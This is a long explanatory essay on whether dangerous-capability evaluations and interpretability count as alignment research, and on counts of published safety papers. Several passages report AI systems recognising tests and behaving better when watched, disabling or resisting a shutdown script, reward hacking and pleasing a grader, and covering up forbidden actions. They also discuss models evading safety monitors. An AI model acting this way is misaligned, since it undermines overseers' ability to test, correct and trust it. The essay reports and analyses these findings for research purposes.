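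None of this shows that METR's tests made any model more capable, although investors' enthusiasm can bring in money, as ChatGPT's success did. Developers do treat detailed evidence about capabilities as valuable to their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Much of that evidence presumably concerned Anthropic's own methods, which an outside tester running an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed.

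### The case for counting them

Supporters can point to decisions that depend on these evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and many developers have since published thresholds at which they will add safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, notes that such "if-then" commitments rely on accurate evaluations. Companies need them to tell when a model is dangerous enough to require the promised safeguards.

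An argument that a model is safe may also rest on its inability to do harm. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic made several claims to support its view that misalignment was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Some were directly about alignment, including that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concerned monitoring and blocking harmful actions.

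Capability evaluations help determine how much alignment research has to achieve, and by when. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a 10% chance that such a model could get past its monitors. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000. If the next model could certainly get past its monitors, alignment researchers would have to reduce the chance of misalignment to 0.1% to keep the risk the same.

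Capability evaluations can also be necessary for detecting misalignment. Anyone applying the Codex test must first find out whether the model could have given the better answer. If a model can recognise tests and choose to do badly on them, the results of capability evaluations also depend partly on its alignment.

These arguments show that alignment researchers need capability evaluations, but not that the evaluations are themselves alignment research. Astronomers need good lenses, but not everyone who grinds lenses is an astronomer. The arguments are most convincing for elicitation research that tries to distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that will not, because that research studies the model's inclinations as well as its abilities.

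The practical argument also depends on people agreeing about when a model has crossed a threshold, and recently they have disagreed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, requires that capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and that AI's own work plausibly explains the difference. In September Anthropic wrote that its measures showed no such sustained doubling. In early November it stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

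Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between its last two risk reports. There may have been good reasons, but a company that sets and revises its own thresholds, and measures its own models against them, has a lot of influence over whether it has to act on them. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

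### Safety and governance without alignment

A middle position is that dangerous capability evaluations belong to AI safety or AI governance, but not to alignment. Casper and Mindermann's classification supports this by treating the evaluations as risk assessment. Shevlane's original scheme also supports it, because it named alignment evaluations separately. On this view, METR's work is not alignment research but can be just as important. The position also gives funders a reason to support both, because progress on measuring a danger does not reduce the need to prevent it.

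Recent proposals to "pace the frontier", or slow the advance of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up, fit the middle position well. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Companies would therefore use capability measurements to decide when to stop, and would need progress in oversight research before continuing.

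Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that companies should share such data. He wrote that uncertainty about alignment was the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

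| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also feared that such a limit would encourage companies to pre-train smaller models and post-train them more heavily, which might be less safe. This fear is reasonable, given the evidence that o3 learned to please its grader during reinforcement learning.

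Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the evasion tests come close to alignment research. A model might fail to evade a monitor because the model is weak or because the monitor is good, so a team could use the same test to improve its monitors. The other two would be just as useful to someone who had no interest in alignment and only wanted to know how fast the industry was moving.

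Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require some of this testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a model's release or even the company's internal use of it. Amodei argued that no one should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

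For biology and cybersecurity, these outside testers could do much of their work with dangerous capability evaluations, because the harmful intention may come from a criminal rather than the model. Loss of control, however, depends on what the model itself is inclined to do. A licensed tester that measured only abilities could warn that a model was able to escape its developers' control, but would need alignment evaluations to judge whether the model was likely to try.

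Pacing may also require an official boundary between capabilities work and everything else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the computing power that companies may use to improve capabilities. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does toward the limit, but they want companies to be free to use their remaining computing power for safety. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let a company relabel its capabilities work to avoid the limit. They also regard activities that need little computing power as negligible, so the classification of a small evaluation would hardly matter under their scheme.

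## Does interpretability belong to alignment or to the science of deep learning?

Interpretability researchers study what a network computes between its inputs and outputs, which most evaluations don't examine. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two reasons for studying this. It would be scientifically useful to know how AIs work, and practically useful to find the parts of a network that cause dishonesty or bias and redesign them. The second reason is an alignment aim, but the first would appeal even to someone who had no worries about AI. Anthropic, which does a lot of interpretability work, lists Alignment and Interpretability as separate teams on its *Research* page, and describes interpretability as "a foundation for AI safety".

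### The main methods

A neural network processes text in layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. Researchers can record these numbers exactly and change them while the model runs, but the numbers have no obvious meaning.

The simplest way to find meaning in them is probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from the activations. As an invented example, suppose that a layer produces only two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and that researchers want to know whether the model registers that a prompt is a test. Test prompts produce activations of about (2, 1), and ordinary requests about (0, 1). A linear probe estimates the probability of a test as

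$$p(\text{test}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF, and training sets $w$ and $b$. With $w = (3, 0)$ and $b = -3$, the probe gives 95% for the test prompts and 5% for the ordinary ones.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall another problem in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field: bad experimental design made many early probes seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

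Steering tests whether the model uses the information. In the example, the average activations for tests and ordinary requests differ by (2, 0). If researchers subtract (2, 0) from the activations for a test prompt, they get (0, 1), the same as for an ordinary request. If the model then behaves as it does with ordinary requests, it was probably relying on that information. The same operation can be used to control the model, so steering also interests people who don't care how the network works.

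Tracing a circuit means finding the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. The standard example is how a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". The model contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One head records at each token which token came before it, so each B carries the record "preceded by A". When the model reaches the final A, another head, called an induction head, attends to the tokens with that record and makes B more likely as the next token. The same circuit can help a model predict "Okafor" after "Professor" if "Professor Okafor" appeared earlier in the text.

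The last method, decomposing activations into features, deals with an awkward fact about neurons, the individual numbers in a layer. Some seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover these combinations, or features. It approximates the activations as $\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is, which can't be negative. A typical training loss is

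$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises explanations that need a lot of feature activity. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. The activation (1.2, 1.6) could be French at 1.2 plus legal language at 1.6, or recipes at 2.0. Both fit exactly, but the first has a total activity of 2.8 and the second 2.0, so the SAE will activate the recipe feature.

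*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being readable or true, but they still became more informative as training went on.

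### Looking for what behaviour hides

The main argument for calling interpretability alignment research is that researchers might be able to read a model's aims from its activations, whereas they can't determine those aims from good behaviour alone.

A good example is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. More realistic tests might have helped, but most of the easy ways to produce them relied on text written by a language model, which Sonnet 4.5 could detect. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead found a direction in the model's activations that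 corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

The true rate may be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the awareness. It may also be lower, because the subtracted direction could have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour the researchers were measuring. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. They also describe today's alignment tests in general as highly contrived. Still, 0% was clearly the wrong number to rely on, and researchers found the error by using the model's internals.

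Other audits look for hidden goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal practised finding it. Nanda and colleagues thought this work was valuable but noted that the searchers had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task amounted to a fancy text search. The natural language method depends less on such data. On a benchmark in which an AI agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions beat the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

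Probes can also monitor a model in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. But if the probes work well outside the company's own tests, they could catch cheating that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning.

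Researchers can sometimes explain a model's misbehaviour without examining its internals. DeepMind's team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, though a later study found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted. DeepMind's investigation was useful for alignment but needed no probes, circuits or SAEs.

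### Science that anyone can use

None of these methods depends on a concern about what AIs want. Saphra and Wiegreffe show that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language, were using probes and studying individual neurons by 2016 or soon after, mostly to learn how networks represent grammar and meaning. An NLP workshop on the subject began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe also connect steering to earlier NLP work, from 2013, that represented words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen".

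Goodfire's customers have varied interests too, and it offers versions of its product for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. A biologist who uses one to study what a network has learned about proteins is doing science and does not need to decide whether the network is aligned.

Findings about how networks work can also help people build better ones, so some alignment researchers argued in 2023 against publishing interpretability results. The case they and others often cite is H3, a network design that Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues presented in "Hungry Hungry Hippos" (2022). The transformer compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Fu and colleagues worked on an alternative that needs less computation, called a state space model, which had been worse than the transformer at language. To find out why, they tested existing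 versions on two artificial tasks. One, taken from Anthropic's research on induction heads, was to repeat whatever had followed a token the last time it appeared, as those heads do. The existing versions did badly, so the team designed H3 to store earlier tokens and compare them with later ones.

H3 solved both tasks. On ordinary web text it came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. Interpretability did influence the work, as the team acknowledged, but it supplied a diagnosis and a target rather than the design. The other task, looking up a value that had appeared next to a given key, was older than the research on induction heads and tested much the same ability. Fu and colleagues might well have reached a similar design with that task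 alone. The case shows that interpretability can help capabilities research, but it is weak evidence that interpretability has sped up AI by much.

### What "mechanistic" means

The argument over whether interpretability is alignment research overlaps with one about the word "mechanistic". Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image model's answer. The term first appeared publicly in 2020. Looking for circuits was new in image research, but when Olah's colleagues moved on to language models in 2021, academics had already been pursuing similar goals there for years.

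Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use. They give different answers about, for example, a university linguist who trains a probe to detect grammar:

| Meaning | What it covers | Does the linguist's probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal steps inside a network | No, because it shows only a correlation |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
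| Narrow cultural | Research from the community that grew up around Olah's work | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads would not meet it, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern.

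The cultural meanings matter most for the dispute over alignment. Many members of the newer community came from outside machine learning because they feared that AI threatened human survival, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on forums such as LessWrong. Academics complained that the community kept reinventing old methods. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote a popular guide that distinguished the field partly by its "culture" and "research taste". He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which had used it to edit what a model knew.

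Sorting work by its authors' community has the same defect as sorting it by intention, because it can put identical experiments in different categories. Charities associated with effective altruism granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and Saphra and Wiegreffe think funding and student interest encouraged academics to adopt the name. A paper with "mechanistic" in its title may therefore be about a model's goals, its grammar or almost anything else inside it.

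### Doubts about the theory of impact

Other criticism came from people who cared about alignment. In "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of Nanda's published list of reasons for doing interpretability research. Segerie argued that using interpretability to detect deception was out of reach, and that other approaches were more promising for most of the purposes on the list. Later that year, in a written debate called "How useful is mechanistic interpretability?", Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that existing explanations captured too little of what makes models perform well.

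When researchers replace a layer's activations with an SAE's approximation, the model gets worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, roughly estimated that it usually becomes as bad as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers had reported this drop in performance on a linear scale, which hid its size. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take more computing power as the loss falls. Nanda replied that the loss is hard to convert into computing power, but thought Bushnaq's point seemed true. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

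When Rob Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. According to the introduction to the interview, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they combine interpretability with other methods. This is a reasonable approach to mistakes and ordinary misbehaviour, but it is weaker against a model that is hiding something, because the concepts it misses may include the hidden ones.

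### Two teams change course

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems it considered critical to making AGI go well. Its experience with SAEs was an important reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mainly by how closely and how sparsely they approximated the activations, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant in practice. The team learned more by trying SAEs on particular tasks. For instance, its prediction that a probe built from SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe turned out to be mostly false. SAEs were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they did no better than simple steering.

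Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to choose a real goal, such as catching a model that schemes against its developers, and a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. They suggest following curiosity for about two weeks before checking whether it has led anywhere. Their approach includes methods such as steering, which use a model's internals without explaining them, and work like the study of Gemini, which explains a model without using its internals. They say that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter.

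Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that demanding a path to impact in advance discourages discoveries like Newton's and Darwin's. He doubted that either could have predicted how their theories would change the world. He distinguished between scientific research that tries to make models more aligned, engineering research with the same aim, and work that mainly persuades politicians or executives. He classed ambitious interpretability as science. He considered pragmatic interpretability nominally engineering, but feared it would drift towards persuasion. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently when tested could help someone fix them, or could merely produce more alarming evidence.

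Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning, among other methods, could make the difference between catastrophe and survival. He added that what Ngo called "engineering" included much that most people would call science. Another commenter doubted that curiosity was a safe guide, because until recently it had been the main driver of AI progress. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers set this aside in favour of scores that are easier to measure. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

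Ngo prefers research on cognition to research on behaviour, so he sees the scientific character of the older interpretability work as a reason to call it alignment research. He named mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations as almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* entry similarly classifies the older approach as cognitive research aimed at the worst case. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks took the announcement as support for his scepticism about interpretability. He wrote that this scepticism was why he had left it out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

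A year later Anthropic made a similar change. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic has to explain what the models were doing. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026)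 similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective.

These developments have strengthened the case for interpretability as alignment research since 2023, when critics could say that no one had a pressing use for it. But Anthropic's team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also still does basic science. In October, for instance, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved way of reading out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. This method could help an auditor look for hidden motives or a product team find out why a model gets sums wrong.

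The pragmatic turn also has critics. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who study model internals have to do extra work and still outperform simpler methods, so the projects that survive will be those that do, whether or not they explain anything. It is also sceptical of translating activations into text, because the translator may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. Nanda's team would probably accept the first point as a description of what it wants. A safety method that works less well than reading the model's output has little to recommend it, unless one expects reading the output to stop working.

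### A question about networks in general

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is a recent example of the older kind of research. In it, Nick Cammarata, who studied the original circuits with Olah, asks whether networks really mix unrelated concepts in their neurons. If they do, researchers have to untangle a network with something like an SAE before they can study it. Cammarata now thinks he and Olah misread their best-known example of superposition, and that ordinary, mostly fixable problems produced much of the apparent mess.

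Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, while nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most apparent mixtures develop naturally as a neuron's function expands. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

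Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how many weak activations one includes. Understandable neurons may also be of little use to an auditor if a deceptive plan involves thousands of them. Still, the InceptionV1 result is relevant to the dispute over spillovers, because engineers had made those architectural changes to help deep networks learn, and the changes happened to make the network easier to understand. Capabilities research can therefore help interpretability, just as interpretability research on induction heads helped the designers of H3.

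Cammarata's question is about networks in general, and the answer would be just as interesting if every model were perfectly aligned. This part of the work looks like basic science by the intention test. But if he is right, alignment researchers would benefit a great deal, because an auditor could study a model's own neurons instead of an SAE's imperfect copy of them.

### Was the earlier work alignment research?

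The changes at DeepMind and Anthropic are not an admission that the earlier work was science instead of alignment. Nanda and colleagues say they had hoped that a deep understanding of networks would eventually help AGI go well, though in practice they focused on the understanding. Asked whether they are giving up, they answer "Maybe?", but the only goal they abandon is complete reverse-engineering. They have withdrawn a claim about the best way to help AGI go well, and still think some of the field should pursue undirected science.

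The changes undermine the habit of counting every interpretability paper as alignment research. For years, people justified projects by saying that understanding would be useful later. The successful Sonnet 4.5 audit gives that argument only mixed support, because research with no alignment purpose was at least as useful there as research that had one. The audit used steering, which owes a good deal to academics who were studying word meanings. The alignment community had put much more effort into SAEs, but they did not improve on steering.

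As with RLHF, it is better to classify particular projects than the whole field. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was alignment research by almost any definition. The work on induction heads was science that both alignment and capabilities researchers could use. Cammarata's essay is science too, but researchers could test its value for alignment fairly directly. They could train hidden goals into several models and give each model to three teams of auditors. One team would study individual neurons, another would use an SAE, and the third would only talk to the model. If the first team found more of the goals than the others, that would show that a general fact about neural networks can be used for alignment.

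## How fast has published alignment research grown?

Researchers have published much more work on alignment and AI safety since 2020, but estimates of the growth differ widely. Two researchers using a narrow definition found 38 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. A group at Georgetown University using a broad one found that output roughly quadrupled in five years and stayed at about 2% of AI research. The two estimates cover different periods and also differ in which disputed kinds of work they include. Most such counts cover AI safety as a whole, not alignment alone.

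### Searching for the word

The simplest method is to count papers with "alignment" in the title or abstract, but this includes papers that use the word in other senses. Machine-translation research on word alignment goes back to the 1990s, as the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) recounts. In image processing, "alignment" can mean lining up two pictures of the same thing. In database research, "ontology alignment" means working out which categories in two databases correspond. *A Markov Model for Ontology Alignment* (2013) gives the example of a car-parts manufacturer that lists "anti_lock_brakes" and a dealership that lists "ABS".

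These other meanings can distort estimates of growth as well as totals. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) searched three archives for "embedding alignment", which means matching the lists of numbers that different systems use to represent words or facts, and found that the use of such representations had kept rising. Some of the growth in papers that mention "alignment" could therefore come from research unrelated to the goals of AI systems.

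Requiring several keywords helps only partly. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts in an archive of research on language and computing and found 1,089 with at least two words from a list about alignment. Grouping these by topic to remove other uses of the words left 790 to read. Only 497 of those were about alignment, fewer than half of the original matches.

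"Value alignment" is a more specific phrase, but authors often use it in passing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known works on the subject. It kept 94, partly because many of the others barely discussed values and partly because the researchers lacked time to read more.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) comes closest to tracking the phrase over time. Its reviewers screened 172 papers, kept 85, and found that publication began in earnest around 2015 and has generally increased since. The sample is small and was selected by hand, so it is evidence that research grew but can't show how fast.

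### Keywords followed by a language model

A common remedy is to search with broad keywords and have a language model discard the irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller did this for their study of collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms included "reward hacking" and "loss of control", but also "testing" and "validation", which can appear in almost any machine-learning paper.

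Roytburg and Miller tested the terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety terms matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the main topic of each paper that matched a term. This cut the total from 11,831 papers to 6,442, of which 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

The second step removed 47% of the matches from NeurIPS but only 2% of those from ICLR, although both are large machine-learning conferences that publish similar work. The keyword search may have worked differently on the two, which would make comparisons between conferences unreliable. The second step also can't recover safety papers that contain none of the keywords, because it applies a language model only to the matches.

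*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure on papers about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from five companies and six American universities. Its keywords, which included "control", "evaluation" and "benchmarking", matched about half of the papers. A language model then rejected around two-thirds of these, leaving 1,178 "safety and reliability" papers out of 9,439, or 12%.

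This share is much higher than other researchers report, for two reasons. Strauss and colleagues included privacy, bias, policy and most kinds of testing. They also compared safety papers only with other papers on generative AI from leading institutions, which left out the large amount of applied work that Ngo calls applications research.

### Reading every abstract

Language models are now cheap enough that researchers can use them to classify every paper, without a keyword search. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used them to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics.

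Silva and Oduro gave the model four classes. "AI safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. "AI ethics" covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The third class covered ordinary reliability and explanation, and the fourth covered everything else. They kept reliability separate so that general improvements would not count as safety, and cited Ren and colleagues' paper on safetywashing in support.

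They also wrote rules for borderline cases. Work on inputs designed to fool a model counted as safety for language models but as reliability for narrow image models. Social bias in language models usually went to ethics. Interpretability counted as safety if it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the researchers studied only toy models. This last rule assumes an answer to the dispute over interpretability, and it affects the total more than any other rule.

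The classification had two steps. In the first, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek classified each paper by its title and abstract. It was instructed to label unclear cases as safety or ethics, because the second step could remove papers but not restore them. This produced 3,172 safety papers. In the second step, a related model assessed whether safety was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

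A separate classification of all papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) found very similar shares, and its data continue into 2026:

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021–2022 | 126 (0.7%) | 79 (0.8%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
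| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | Not covered | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

In the first series, the number of safety papers roughly doubled each year on average, with the largest jump between 2023 and 2024. Part of this growth came from the conferences themselves, which accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The share of papers about safety also rose about 13-fold, so the number of safety papers rose about 38-fold. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213, but their share changed little, and in 2025 safety papers outnumbered them for the first time.

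The agreement between the two series is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because their data and methods overlap. The three conferences in one series are among the ten in the other, both teams used DeepSeek models, and they defined the classes in similar ways. Two teams that make the same debatable choice about interpretability will get similar totals even if the choice is a bad one.

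### How reliable are the labels?

Silva and Oduro checked their results by repeating both steps on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. In the first step, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. But most machine-learning papers are obviously neither, so two careless models would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

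$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 for the first step, which is very good.

In the second step, the models agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is 0.46. Silva and Oduro point out that kappa falls sharply when most papers get the same label, as they did here, and that a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79. They still call this label their weakest.

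One of them then labelled every disputed case by hand, and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes over the second step but only 12 of 30 over the first. In the other 18, the original model had kept papers that it should have dropped and that the second step was meant to remove. Nobody checked for mistakes the two models shared.

The labels are good enough to show that safety research at these conferences grew very quickly, since labeling errors could not plausibly explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282. But they are too uncertain to support conclusions from small differences, such as there being 69 more safety papers than ethics papers in 2025.

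Silva and Oduro made the count to find out whether safety research addresses racism against Black people, as they argue it should. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community. Their rules classify most research on bias as ethics, so this result follows partly from the definition, as they acknowledge. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, in any class. Only three described the racial harm as a safety issue. That suggests the narrow definition matches how most researchers write, although it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

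### Similar totals, different papers

Roytburg and Miller's papers with only safety terms made up 2.8% of their collection, and Silva and Oduro's safety papers made up 3.1% of theirs. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the two teams had found the same field. Silva and Oduro checked by matching titles, and found 4,317 of the earlier study's papers in their own data. These included 1,882 that the earlier study had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's model had classed them as follows:

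| Class in *Whose Safety?* | Share of the earlier study's safety papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

So the two teams agreed on barely a quarter of these papers. One reason is that Roytburg and Miller followed the broad agenda of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which includes robustness and uncertainty. Another is that some papers use the vocabulary of safety in a different sense. For example, "conservative" reinforcement learning usually means training a system to avoid actions for which there is little data, and researchers may use it simply to get better results.

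The teams agreed much more about ethics. Silva and Oduro's model classified 81% of the earlier study's ethics papers as ethics. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, it classified 97% of the matched papers as either ethics or safety, compared with 37% at NeurIPS. The boundary of safety research is therefore hardest to draw at the large machine-learning conferences, where nearly all the growth has occurred.

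### The largest count

*The state of global AI safety research*, a report from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives a far higher total of about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, with output growing by 315% over that period. But AI research as a whole also grew, and safety made up only about 2% of it. Semafor, which reported the finding in April 2024, added that safety accounted for 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, compared with 1% of those by Chinese authors.

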